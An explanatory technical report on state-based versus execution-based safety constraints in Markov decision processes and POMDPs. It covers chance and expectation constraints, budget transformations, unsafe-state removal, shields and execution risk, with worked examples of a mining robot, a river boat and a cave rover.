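# State-based and execution-based safety constraints in sequential planning

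## Background: plans, runs and two kinds of safety rule

Sequential planning is the problem of choosing actions one after another when each action changes the situation for the next choice and chance affects the result. A robot navigating a building faces this problem, and so do engineers restoring power after a fault. Most methods look for the plan with the best average outcome, but such a plan can still turn out badly. A plan that gives a reward of 100 half the time and nothing the other half averages 50, more than a plan that always gives 20, yet anyone who needs at least 10 should choose the second plan. Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs (Technical Report)*, used these numbers to motivate planning with a guaranteed minimum.

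A safety constraint is a condition that a plan must meet, however high its average payoff. Some constraints forbid certain states of the world, such as two cars in collision. Others apply to the cumulative result of a whole course of action, for example by requiring its total payoff to be at least a stated minimum. Chatterjee and colleagues called constraints on states "state-based" and their own constraint, on the total payoff, "execution-based". Both terms rely on a standard model of acting when outcomes depend on chance.

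### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function δ and a reward function r. Here δ(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking that action in s. At each step, the planner sees the current state, picks an action, receives the reward and moves to a new state drawn at random according to δ.

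*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of an office robot that collects empty soda cans. Its state is its battery charge, which is either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the charge is low, return to its base to recharge. If it searches when the charge is high, the charge stays high with probability α and otherwise drops to low. If it searches when the charge is low, the battery may run out, and then someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue.

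Under the Markov assumption, the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the process got there. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the modeller, who must include in the state everything about the past that affects the future. A safety rule can still depend on parts of the past that the state leaves out. For example, the can-collecting robot's battery level is enough to predict what it will encounter next, but doesn't record how many times the robot has been rescued, so a limit on rescues depends on information outside the state.

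A policy is a rule that chooses the next action from what the planner has observed so far. It may pick one action outright or assign probabilities to several. Following a policy produces a run, one complete sequence of states and actions:

ρ = s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ s₂ a₂ …

Papers also call a run a play, execution or trajectory. Because of chance, a single policy can produce many different runs. A policy can produce a run if every action in it has positive probability under the policy and every state transition has positive probability under δ. A guarantee "on every run" covers all such runs, including the very unlikely ones.

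The horizon is the number of steps over which a plan is evaluated. With a finite horizon, the planner considers only the next k steps. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, called this somewhat inconvenient, since one rarely knows the right k exactly. Good behaviour also depends on how many steps remain, because the best action on the last step may be quite different from the best action with many steps left. An infinite horizon has no last step. It can still represent tasks that end, as Sutton and Barto describe, by treating the end of the task as an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives no reward. This turns a finite sequence of events into an infinite run with the same total reward.

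### Hidden states, beliefs and belief supports

Often the planner cannot tell which state it is in. For example, a corridor may look like a corner to a robot with poor sensors. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP with a set of observations and a function O, where O(o | s) is the probability of observing o in state s. The planner can base its choices only on its history, meaning its past actions and observations, so a policy for a POMDP maps histories to actions.

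Histories grow without limit, so planners usually condense them. A belief b is a probability distribution over the states the planner might be in, given its history. After action a and observation o, the new belief in a state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) · Σₛ δ(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state s′ after the action, the factor O(o | s′) weights it by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the correct belief is enough for maximising expected reward, because further details of the planner's past would add no information about the current state and would not help it increase that reward.

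Their example has four squares in a row, with the goal on the third. The planner can recognise the goal, but the other squares look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall at either end leaves the planner where it is. At first the planner gives each of the three ordinary squares a probability of one third. It moves east and does not see the goal. Squares 1, 2 and 4 now have probabilities 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It moves east again and still does not see the goal, and the probabilities become 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736.

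The belief has shifted heavily towards the fourth square, but the same squares remain possible. The set of states with positive probability under the belief is called the belief support. The planner can use the support alone to check whether a bad outcome is possible, but it needs the probabilities to calculate how likely one is. The support is therefore often enough for a rule that must hold without exception, while a rule that tolerates a small risk requires the probabilities.

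### Discounted payoff

To compare runs, the planner needs a single number for each. Adding up the rewards works for a finite run, but on an infinite one the sum may have no limit; a reward of 1 at every step already adds up to infinity. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards. The discounted payoff of a run is

Disc(ρ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … = Σ γⁱ r(sᵢ, aᵢ)

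where i runs over all steps from 0 onwards. If no reward exceeds R in size, the payoff cannot exceed the value G of a run that earns R at every step. That run looks the same one step later, except that everything in it is worth γ times as much, so G = R + γG, and hence G = R/(1−γ). With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, no infinite run can pay more than 10.

The lecture notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* use the same argument in a proof to show that the rewards after the first T steps add at most γᵀR/(1−γ) to a run's total discounted reward. For R = 100 and γ = 1/2, the total can reach 200, but all the steps after the tenth can contribute less than 0.2. The early steps therefore determine the total almost completely, though not exactly while further rewards are possible.

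There are two common readings of γ. On the economic reading, a later reward is worth less today, as money is. On the other, γ reflects the chance that the process breaks down. If a machine has probability p of failing at the end of each day, tomorrow's income counts for 1−p of today's, so γ = 1−p. The choice of reading matters a good deal to a planner who wants guarantees, as the mining robot example below shows. It hardly matters if the planner cares only about averages, because the discounted sum equals the expected total reward when the process stops with probability 1−γ at each step.

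### The two constraints

Let X be a set of forbidden states. A run satisfies a state-based constraint when

sᵢ ∉ X for every step i

Let t be a payoff threshold. A run satisfies an execution-based constraint of the kind that Chatterjee and colleagues studied when

Disc(ρ) = Σ γⁱ r(sᵢ, aᵢ) ≥ t

A run that breaks the state-based rule does so at a definite step, and the state at that step is enough to show the violation. A shortfall in payoff can also be detected after finitely many steps, because eventually the rewards still possible are too small to close the gap. Detecting it requires the running total and the number of steps taken, neither of which has to be part of the state. Two runs can pass through the same states but stay in them for different lengths of time and end with different payoffs.

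Both formulas apply to a single run, whereas a policy can produce many, so a complete constraint also has to settle how many of the runs must comply. The kind of rule and the strictness of the guarantee vary independently:

| Strictness | Forbidden states X | Payoff threshold t |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee on every run | No run enters X | Every run pays at least t |
| Chance constraint with risk bound Δ | The probability of entering X is at most Δ | The probability of a payoff below t is at most Δ |
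| Expectation constraint | The average number of visits to X stays within a limit | The average payoff is at least t |

Work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns its policy from experience, makes the same distinctions under other names. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) list separate bounds on the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states and on the probability of visiting any of them. They also list a constraint that keeps the discounted sum of costs under a limit with probability one. An upper limit on costs is equivalent to a lower limit on payoff with the signs reversed, so this is the strict form of the execution-based constraint.

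For discounted totals with bounded rewards, a policy meets the threshold t with probability one exactly when it meets it on every run. Suppose a policy can produce a run whose total is below t. After enough steps of that run, the remaining rewards are too small to make up the shortfall, so every run with the same opening also falls short. The opening has finitely many steps, each with positive probability, so the policy misses the threshold with positive probability. The argument is simpler for forbidden states, where the opening ends at the first visit to X.

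The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "state-wise" more narrowly than this report uses "state-based". It reserves the term for hard constraints that depend only on the current state and are neither cumulative nor probabilistic, such as collision avoidance for cars. This definition specifies both what a rule depends on and how strictly it must hold. A rule that limits the chance of a collision to one in a thousand would not meet it, but the rule is state-based in this report because it concerns entry into forbidden states.

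### Where the terms come from

The contrast between the two kinds of safety rule comes from the related-work discussion in the 2017 paper. Chatterjee and colleagues were looking for policies with the highest average payoff among those whose every run has a payoff of at least t. They said the closest earlier work was probably *RAO* (Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016), which introduced the search algorithm RAO* for planning under a limit on risk. RAO* also maximises expected payoff subject to a constraint, but the constraint is that the policy has to keep the process away from certain "violating" states, and the horizon is finite.

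Chatterjee and colleagues considered the difference in the constraint more important than the difference in horizon. They wrote that whether a run reaches the threshold "cannot be determined solely by looking at the set of states" in it. One has to consider the whole infinite run, which they said "requires very different techniques".

The two problems also differ in strictness. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) formally restates the 2016 problem. Given a POMDP, a number of steps N, a set of violating states and a risk bound Δ, the task is to maximise the expected payoff over the N steps while keeping the probability of entering a violating state within Δ. The 2016 problem therefore has forbidden states, a finite horizon and a tolerated risk, whereas the 2017 problem has a payoff threshold,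 an infinite horizon and no tolerated risk. These features can be combined differently. A ban on collisions can apply for ever, and the 2018 paper begins with a payoff threshold over a fixed number of steps and a positive risk bound. So if a method works for one of the two problems and fails on the other, the cause may be the horizon or the strictness of the guarantee rather than the kind of constraint.

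### The mining robot

The 2017 paper contains a model small enough to work through by hand. A robot has to mine ore of one of two types. It cannot see which type it faces, but type 1 has probability 0.9 and type 2 has probability 0.1. The robot has four actions:

| Action | If the ore is type 1 | If the ore is type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe mode | Mines the ore with probability 0.6; otherwise nothing changes | The same |
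| Mode 1 | Mines the ore | Fails for good |
| Mode 2 | Fails for good | Mines the ore |
| Sense | Reveals the type, at the cost of one step | The same |

Once the robot has sensed the type, it mines the ore without risk on its next action. Mining leads to a state called "mined". The robot's next step from there earns a reward of 100 and takes it to a final state. Both the final state and the failure state are absorbing. All other rewards are zero, and the discount factor is 1/2, so each step of delay halves the value of the ore.

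The robot starts with the belief (0.9, 0.1), whose support contains both types. If it tries the safe mode and fails, the new probability of type 1 is (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.9, the same as before, because failure has probability 0.4 on either type. The failed attempt uses a step but gives no information about the ore. Sensing, by contrast, reduces the support to a single type.

The policy with the highest average uses mode 1 at once. With probability 0.9 the ore is of type 1, the robot reaches the "mined" state after one step, and the reward of 100 counts for 50. With probability 0.1 the robot can no longer reach the "mined" state and gets 0, so the average is 0.9 × 50 = 45. A robot that senses first reaches the "mined" state after two steps, and its reward counts for 100/4 = 25. It gets this amount whichever type the ore is, so 25 is both its average and its worst case.

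Whether the 25 is guaranteed depends on what γ represents. If γ = 1/2 means that a reward two steps away is worth a quarter as much, the robot that senses first is certain to get something worth 25. If it means an even chance of breaking down after each step, the same robot collects 100 with probability 1/4 and nothing with probability 3/4, so 25 is only an average. A designer who wants to account for breakdowns should model them as transitions to a failure state, so that those runs count towards the worst case.

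## Deciding which kind of constraint a requirement is

Safety requirements usually start out in ordinary language, such as "the robot must not hit anyone" or "the investment must return enough to live on." Turning one into a constraint that a planner can use requires answering two questions. The first is whether two runs can visit the same states when only one of them is acceptable. The second is whether the requirement must hold on every run, with probability one, with some lower probability, or only on average.

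### The same-states test

Suppose the mining robot needs a payoff of at least 5 and the ore is of type 1. In one run, it tries the safe mode twice without success, senses the type and mines the ore with mode 1. It reaches the "mined" state after four steps, so the reward of 100 is discounted to 100/16 = 6.25. In another run, it fails three times before sensing the type, so it reaches the "mined" state after five steps and gets 100/32 = 3.125.

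Both runs visit the same four states: type 1 ore that the robot has not yet identified, type 1 ore that it has identified, "mined" and the final state. Only the faster run meets the threshold, but forbidding any set of states would exclude either both runs or neither. No set of forbidden states can therefore express the requirement, so it is execution-based, as Chatterjee and colleagues said of payoff thresholds in general.

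A ban on collisions is a state-based constraint. If a run is unacceptable because it contains a collision state, any other run through the same states contains that state too.

The result of the test depends on what the model includes in the state. If the designer adds a step counter to the mining robot's state, the two runs no longer visit the same states. The designer can then exclude the slower run but not the faster one by forbidding every state in which four steps have passed and the ore is still unmined. Similarly, adding the remaining requirement (the payoff still to be earned) to the state lets the designer express thresholds in general as forbidden states. A designer should therefore apply the test before adding counters or running totals.

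Some rules also pass the test without being bans. If a robot must return to its base at some point, two runs through the same states are either both acceptable or both unacceptable, but the rule requires a visit instead of forbidding one. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) describes the two kinds of rule as duals, because a run reaches a target exactly when it does not stay outside the target forever. A designer who finds no pair of conflicting runs should therefore also check that a single visit to some state is enough to make a run unacceptable.

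### How strong the guarantee has to be

A guarantee that holds on every run does not depend on the transition probabilities. As Gaba puts it, the planner treats chance as an adversary. A guarantee that holds with probability one is slightly weaker because it allows exceptions whose combined probability is zero.

A requirement can hold with probability one without holding on every run. For example, if a mining robot repeats the safe mode until it succeeds, the probability that the ore is still unmined after n attempts is 0.4ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the robot eventually mines the ore with probability one. But the requirement "the robot eventually mines the ore" is false on the one infinite run in which every attempt fails.

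The two guarantees are equivalent for avoiding forbidden states and for achieving a discounted payoff of at least t, because any violation shows after finitely many steps. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) also notes this equivalence for forbidden states, and *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) adds that avoiding them is no easier if the planner only has to get the probability of success as close to 1 as desired. The guarantees can differ when a violation may not show after any finite number of steps, as when something must eventually happen or when the requirement concerns an average over an infinite run.

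The exact wording of a threshold can matter. The robot that keeps repeating the safe mode gets a payoff of more than 0 with probability one, although the run in which every attempt fails pays exactly 0. It does not get at least 5 with probability one, because the first four attempts fail with probability 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, and the payoff is then at most 3.125. With a threshold of 5, the policy therefore satisfies a chance constraint that tolerates a 3% risk, but neither of the strict guarantees. It easily meets an expectation constraint with the same threshold, since its average payoff is 37.5.

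A requirement on the average can allow much larger risks. The earlier gamble between 100 and 0 meets a required average of 10, even though half its runs fall below 10. Raising the required average to 50 makes this worse, because the gamble still qualifies but a policy that always yields 20 no longer does.

Papers on safe learning often impose constraints of this type, and their guarantees need careful reading. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers safety "with high probability", but defines safety as a limit on the expected cost. This means that, with high probability over the randomness of learning and model sampling, every policy the method selects has an expected cost within the limit. The paper notes that this does not guarantee that the cost of each run will be.

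### Seven formulations

The 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues covers seven common formulations of a safety constraint for runs of fixed length. In the table, c is the cost of each step, between 0 and 1, d is a limit on cost or visits, X is a set of unsafe states, and Δ is a risk bound.

| Formulation | Condition | Kind of rule | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σ γⁱ c(sᵢ, aᵢ)] ≤ d | Execution-based | Average |
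| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[Σ γⁱ 1(sᵢ ∈ X)] ≤ d | State-based | Average |
| Joint chance constraint | Pr(sᵢ ∈ X for some i) ≤ Δ | State-based | Stated probability |
| Expected cost of each step | E[c(sᵢ, aᵢ)] ≤ dᵢ for every i | State-based if the limits are fixed | Average |
| Almost-sure total cost | Pr(Σ γⁱ c(sᵢ, aᵢ) ≤ d) = 1 | Execution-based | Probability one |
| Almost-sure step cost, constant limit | Pr(c(sᵢ, aᵢ) ≤ d) = 1 for every i | State-based | Probability one |
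| Almost-sure step cost, varying limit | Pr(c(sᵢ, aᵢ) ≤ dᵢ) = 1 for every i | State-based if the limits are fixed | Probability one |

The symbol 1(sᵢ ∈ X) equals 1 when the state is unsafe and 0 otherwise. A limit on step cost forbids certain state-action pairs. It counts as state-based here because the designer can record the latest action in the state, along with the step number if the limit varies. With finitely many states and actions, every finite run has positive probability, so "probability one" in the table means every run.

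No formulation in the table limits the probability that the total cost is too high. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies this constraint and describes it as harder than limiting the expected total, because the probability depends on the tail of the cost distribution, not its mean.

Wachi and colleagues call the limit on expected visits to unsafe states the "state constraint", but it is weaker than that name suggests because it restricts only a discounted average. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a visit at step 50 counts for 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. A policy that enters an unsafe state once in every run, at step 50, would therefore satisfy a limit of 0.01.

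### Turning one formulation into another

Wachi and colleagues also work out how the formulations relate. They say that one can be transformed into another if, for any constraint of the original form, there are costs and limits in the new form that permit exactly the same policies. Their main lemma replaces a limit on total cost with a limit on each step. It uses a variable η, the budget left:

η₀ = d, ηᵢ₊₁ = (ηᵢ − c(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / γ

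Dividing by γ converts the remaining budget to the units of the next step, where each unit of cost adds less to the total. The lemma is that a run's total cost is at most d exactly when c(sᵢ, aᵢ) ≤ ηᵢ at every step. If a step's cost exceeds the remaining budget, η becomes negative and stays negative, because no later cost can be below zero. If no step's cost exceeds the remaining budget, the final budget is at least zero, so the total is within the limit.

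With γ = 1/2 and a budget of 1.5, a run that uses 1 at step 0 has (1.5 − 1)/0.5 = 1 left. If it uses 1 again at step 1, it has nothing left and can then take only actions that use none of the budget. If it uses nothing at step 1, it has 2 left at step 2 and can take an action that uses 1. Even if both runs are in the same state at step 2, that action is acceptable only in the second run.

The lemma turns an almost-sure limit on total cost into a time-varying almost-sure limit on the cost of each step. The idea of tracking the remaining budget comes from Sauté RL, a learning method that adds that budget to the state. The lemma also applies to a payoff threshold t if the designer rewrites the threshold as a limit on total cost. If no reward exceeds R, the cost of each step can be its shortfall, R − r(sᵢ, aᵢ), and the budget is the total from earning R at every step, minus t.

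The transformation works only if the limits may depend on the run so far. Suppose an undiscounted budget of 1 covers two steps. The budget allows a cost of 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, or the reverse. Any fixed pair of limits that permits both runs must allow a cost of 1 at each step, so it also permits a total of 2. The per-step formulation therefore moves the dependence on the past into the limits, and the original requirement is still execution-based.

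*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) introduced the formulation with varying almost-sure limits, and assumes that the planner learns each limit only when it reaches that step. The paper argues that per-step limits are easier to handle than limits on totals, both in theory and in practice. But it points out that a planner can reach a step where every action would break the limit, for example if the limit is 0.1 and every action counts 0.5 against it. The paper's method relies on an emergency stop that resets the process. A planner without one has to look ahead to avoid such dead ends.

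The same lemma, with averages in place of actual costs, turns a limit on expected total cost into limits on the expected cost of each step. These limits are averages of the remaining budget, so they depend on the policy under evaluation. The limit on expected visits is a special case of the limit on expected total cost, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. None of the survey's results turns a limit on an average into an equivalent guarantee on every run. The 2023 paper claims to convert the limit on expected visits into an almost-sure limit, but it defines the cost of a step as the probability of being in an unsafe state. That probability is a fixed number, so requiring the limit to hold with probability one adds no protection for individual runs.

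A policy that meets a limit on the expected number of visits to X also meets a joint chance constraint with the same limit, but the reverse does not always hold. The probability of at least one visit cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities of a visit at each step, which, without discounting, is the expected number of visits. Limiting expected visits to 0.01 therefore limits the risk to 1%. However, a policy that enters X in 1% of its runs and stays there for 50 steps averages 0.5 visits, so it violates the limit on visits even though its risk is acceptable. For this reason, Wachi and colleagues call the limit on visits a conservative approximation.

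Discounting weakens even this one-way guarantee. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the weaker guarantee in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. With 101 steps, γ = 0.99 and a target risk of 1%, it guarantees only that the risk is at most about 1.7%. They found discounting gave better results in practice, and they show how to restore the 1% guarantee by tightening the limit on cost.

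### When an average distorts decisions

Expectation constraints have another weakness that appears while a plan is being carried out. In ordinary planning, Bellman's principle of optimality applies: whatever an optimal policy's first decision, its remaining decisions are optimal from the situation that results. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) proved in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that optimal policies for POMDPs with a limit on expected total cost can violate this principle.

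One example is a rover that has to cross a cave through tunnel A or tunnel B. Wheel damage from rocky ground has a cost of 10, and the expected cost must not exceed 5. Tunnel A has an even chance of being rocky, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. If the sensor indicates rocks, the expected cost of tunnel A is 8, and otherwise it is 2. The two readings are equally likely, so a policy that always takes tunnel A has an expected cost of 5, which is within the limit.

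In the simplified version that Ho and colleagues use for the proof, this policy earns 12, while choosing tunnel B at the start also costs 5 but earns only 10. Under the optimal policy, the rover therefore drives into tunnel A even after the sensor has indicated rocks, although the expected cost is then 8 and tunnel B would satisfy the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". A rover that replanned at that point with the same limit of 5 would switch to tunnel B.

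In their simulations of this example, a leading algorithm for expectation constraints earned an average reward of 12, but in 51% of runs the expected cost, given what the rover had observed, exceeded the limit. When the algorithm replanned at every step, these violations disappeared, but the average reward fell to about 6. That is less than the rover would have earned by choosing tunnel B at the start, because the original plan relied on later decisions that the rover didn't make. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, identify the same mismatch in planners that enforce an average only at the start of each plan.

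A limit on an average can also make a planner too cautious. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) discusses an example by Haviv in which the process may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. With probability 1/2, the process enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever the planner does. Otherwise, the planner chooses between an option that pays $20 per step and spends 10% of the time in bad states, and a safer one that pays $10 per step. The $20 option would bring the average over both cases to 15%, so the planner has to take the safer one. If the process had started at this choice, the $20 option would have been within the limit.

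Chong and colleagues show that the decision is optimal if the limit at that point is 5% instead of 12.5%, because 20% and 5% average to 12.5%. This restores a form of Bellman's principle, but they acknowledge the objection that the planner gives up $10 per step because of a bad outcome it knows it has already avoided.

In both examples, the limit lets good and bad outcomes in different runs offset each other. A limit on every run prevents this, since the remaining budget depends only on what the current run has spent. But such a limit can be very strict. The rover's sensor is never certain, so guaranteeing that every run costs at most 5 would rule out tunnel A however many readings suggested it was clear. Ho and colleagues propose a compromise in which, at every point in the plan, the expected cost so far plus the expected future cost must stay within the original limit. In the simplified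 cave example, their method earned 10 with no violations. An ordinary expectation constraint is still reasonable when low costs in some runs do make up for high costs in others, as with the fuel bill of a large fleet.

### Four requirements

**Collision.** A robot must not hit anything. One collision makes a run unacceptable, so the rule is state-based. A guarantee on every run is possible only if the robot can avoid a collision whatever random events occur. If a gust of wind could push a drone into a wall, the designer needs a chance constraint. Mestres and colleagues give collision avoidance as an example of a limit on the probability of ever leaving a safe region.

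A robot must not run out of power away from its base. If the state includes the battery charge, the rule bans states with an empty battery. If the state includes only the robot's position, the rule is execution-based, because two runs through the same rooms can leave different amounts of charge if one robot took more detours. Checking total energy use at the end of the run would not be enough, because a robot could run out of power halfway even if later recharging would have covered the total. The requirement is then an anytime constraint, which applies at every step. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) covers anytime constraints among other types.

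A limit on a worker's total radiation dose is execution-based because the dose adds up over time, so two hours in a contaminated room gives twice the dose of one hour. A limit on the dose rate would be state-based if each room has a known rate. The total should not be discounted, since later exposure counts as much as earlier exposure. The limit protects individuals, so it should hold on every run. A limit on the average would let one worker's low dose offset another's high one.

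**Minimum return.** An investor needs a portfolio to be worth at least a certain amount after ten years. Two portfolios can go through the same market conditions and end with different values because they held different amounts in shares, so the requirement is execution-based unless the state includes the portfolio's value. The investor can guarantee the amount on every run only if some available asset, such as a bond treated as free of default risk, can secure it. Otherwise the investor has to accept a stated probability of falling short. Requiring an average return would not limit that probability, and raising the required average could lead the investor to choose riskier assets.

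## Keeping a plan out of forbidden states

To stay out of forbidden states, a planner also has to find and avoid every state from which it can no longer rule out entering one. For example, a car speeding towards a wall may already be too close to brake in time, so refusing only the actions that lead straight into a forbidden state is not enough.

### Removing unsafe states

The following procedure finds the states from which some policy avoids the forbidden set X on every run:

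1. Start with the set W of all states outside X.
2. Remove every state in which each action has a positive probability of leading outside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

In the final set W, an action is allowed if all the states it can lead to are also in W.

For example, suppose an unmanned boat surveys a river above a waterfall. The waterfall is the only forbidden state, and it is absorbing.

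| State | Hold position | Go downstream | Head back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | Harbour | Calm water | Harbour |
| Calm water | Calm water | Fast water | Harbour |
| Fast water | Rapids | Rapids | Calm water (0.9) or rapids (0.1) |
| Rapids | Waterfall | Waterfall | Calm water (0.5) or waterfall (0.5) |

At first, W contains the harbour, the calm water, the fast water and the rapids. The first round removes the rapids, because every action there may lead to the waterfall. The second round removes the fast water, because every action there may lead to the rapids. The third round removes nothing, since the boat can hold its position in the harbour or in calm water. The only action not allowed in these two states is going downstream from the calm water.

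After k rounds, W contains exactly the states from which some policy is certain to avoid X for k steps, regardless of random outcomes. This is true for k = 0. A state remains in W after the next round exactly when some action is certain to lead to a state from which X can be avoided for k more steps, which makes k + 1 safe steps in total. H rounds are therefore enough for a horizon of H steps.

For an infinite horizon, the procedure runs until W stops changing. Every round that changes W removes at least one state, so a model with n states needs at most n rounds. Each state in the final W has an action that keeps the process in W, so the planner can keep choosing such actions forever. Any other action has a positive probability of leading to a removed state, from which no policy can guarantee safety. A policy that starts in W therefore meets the guarantee exactly when it takes only actions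 that keep the process in W.

Over an infinite horizon, whether an action is allowed depends only on the current state. The designer can delete all other actions and give the remaining model to any ordinary planner, which solves

V(s) = max over allowed a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ δ(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The result is the best policy among all those that meet the guarantee, since deleting the other actions excludes no policy that meets it.

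Suppose the boat receives a reward of 1 for each step it holds its position in calm water and 5 each time it goes downstream from there, with γ = 0.9. Without the ban, its best policy is to go repeatedly into the fast water and back, which gives an expected discounted reward of about 21.3 starting from the calm water. Each trip has a 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% probability of ending at the waterfall, so a boat that keeps making trips eventually goes over it with probability one. With the ban, the best policy is to stay in the calm water, for a discounted reward of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

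With a finite horizon, the allowed actions also depend on how many steps remain. If the boat has two steps left, it can go downstream from the calm water, because two steps can take it no further than the rapids. With three steps left, the same action could end at the waterfall. A planner that looks two steps ahead, takes one step and then plans again would therefore send the boat into the fast water, where every action could lead to the waterfall within two steps. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) makes the general point that planning over a shortened horizon does not guarantee that an acceptable plan will still exist later, unless the planner also estimates the risk beyond that horizon.

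A guarantee on every run ignores how likely each transition is. The boat would have to stay out of the fast water even if heading back failed once in a million attempts instead of once in ten. This makes the guarantee robust to errors in the probabilities, but it can be very restrictive.

### When the state is hidden

A planner that can't see the state can run the same procedure on belief supports. It treats a support as forbidden if it contains any forbidden state. After action a and observation o, the support B becomes

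B′ = { s′ : δ(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(o | s′) > 0 }

An action is allowed if every observation that could follow leads to a support in the final set.

Suppose the failure state is forbidden in the mining robot example. If the robot knew its ore was type 1, it could safely use mode 1, and if it knew the ore was type 2, it could safely use mode 2. But the initial support contains both types, so either mode might lead to failure, and only the safe mode and sensing are allowed. If the robot had only modes 1 and 2, it would have a safe action for each type of ore but none for the support.

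The ban excludes the policy averaging 45, which uses mode 1 immediately. The best remaining policy repeats the safe mode until it works and averages 37.5.

A model with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports, so the procedure always ends, though it may take a very long time. A model with 20 states can have more than a million supports. The number of possible beliefs, however, is infinite, which matters a great deal once the planner accepts some risk.

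### Shields

A shield is a component that restricts a planner or learning system to allowed actions. It computes the allowed actions in advance, tracks the current state or belief support, and blocks every other action. The system can then pursue reward by any method, including trial and error, without losing the safety guarantee.

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2021) presents two ways to calculate the necessary sets for POMDPs. One repeatedly calls a solver for logical formulas, and the other uses decision diagrams, which store large sets compactly. A ban alone would allow a robot to stand still forever, but here the policy must also reach a goal with probability one.

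Carr, Jansen, Junges and Topcu (2023) combined shields with deep reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. In tasks where rewards were rare, a well-integrated shield could speed up learning and improve the final policy as well as keep the system safe. In their experiments, systems trained with a shield also remained safe after it was removed, but safety is guaranteed only while the shield is in place.

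A shield depends on a correct list of possible transitions. It may block harmless actions if the list includes a transition that never happens, and it may allow an action that leads to a forbidden state if the list leaves out a transition that can happen.

### Accepting a small risk

Often no useful policy is safe on every run. Suppose the boat's engine has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step on the river, and the current then carries the boat over the waterfall. The procedure removes every state except the harbour, where the boat receives no reward. A designer who wants the survey done has to accept a risk bound Δ above zero.

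The bound should cover the whole run, because small risks build up. With a 0.1% risk at each step, the probability of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping the total to 1% over those steps requires a risk of about 0.001% per step. Over an infinite horizon, any constant risk per step makes a violation certain, so a policy can meet a bound below 100% only if its risk per step falls toward zero.

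The usual measure of the total is the execution risk, the probability that a run will enter a forbidden state between the current step and the horizon. Khonji (2023), in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs*, gives a recursion for models in which the planner sees the state. Let r(s) be the probability of failure in state s. For a fixed policy that takes action a in state sₖ, the execution risk is

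ER(sₖ) = r(sₖ) + (1 − r(sₖ)) · Σ δ(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, a) ER(sₖ₊₁)

and at the last step h it is ER(sₕ) = r(sₕ). The first term is the probability of failing now. The second is the probability of surviving now and failing later. If X is a fixed set of forbidden states, r is 1 inside X and 0 outside it.

Suppose the original boat, whose engine never fails, is in calm water with three steps left and plans to go downstream and then head back. If it ends up in the rapids with one step left, its execution risk is 0.5. In the fast water with two steps left, the risk is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The risk at the start is therefore also 0.05.

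Execution risk is the probability of visiting a forbidden state while carrying out the policy. A limit on it is therefore a state-based constraint, although the name suggests an execution-based one.

Planning requires more computation when some risk is allowed, because the planner can no longer judge each state separately. Suppose the boat learns at the start whether the day is clear or foggy, each with probability 1/2, and its total risk may be at most 5%. It could make one trip whatever the weather, for a total risk of 5%, or two trips on clear days, with a risk of 9.75%, and none on foggy days, for a total of just under 4.9%. So whether a second trip is acceptable on a clear day depends on what the boat would have done in fog.

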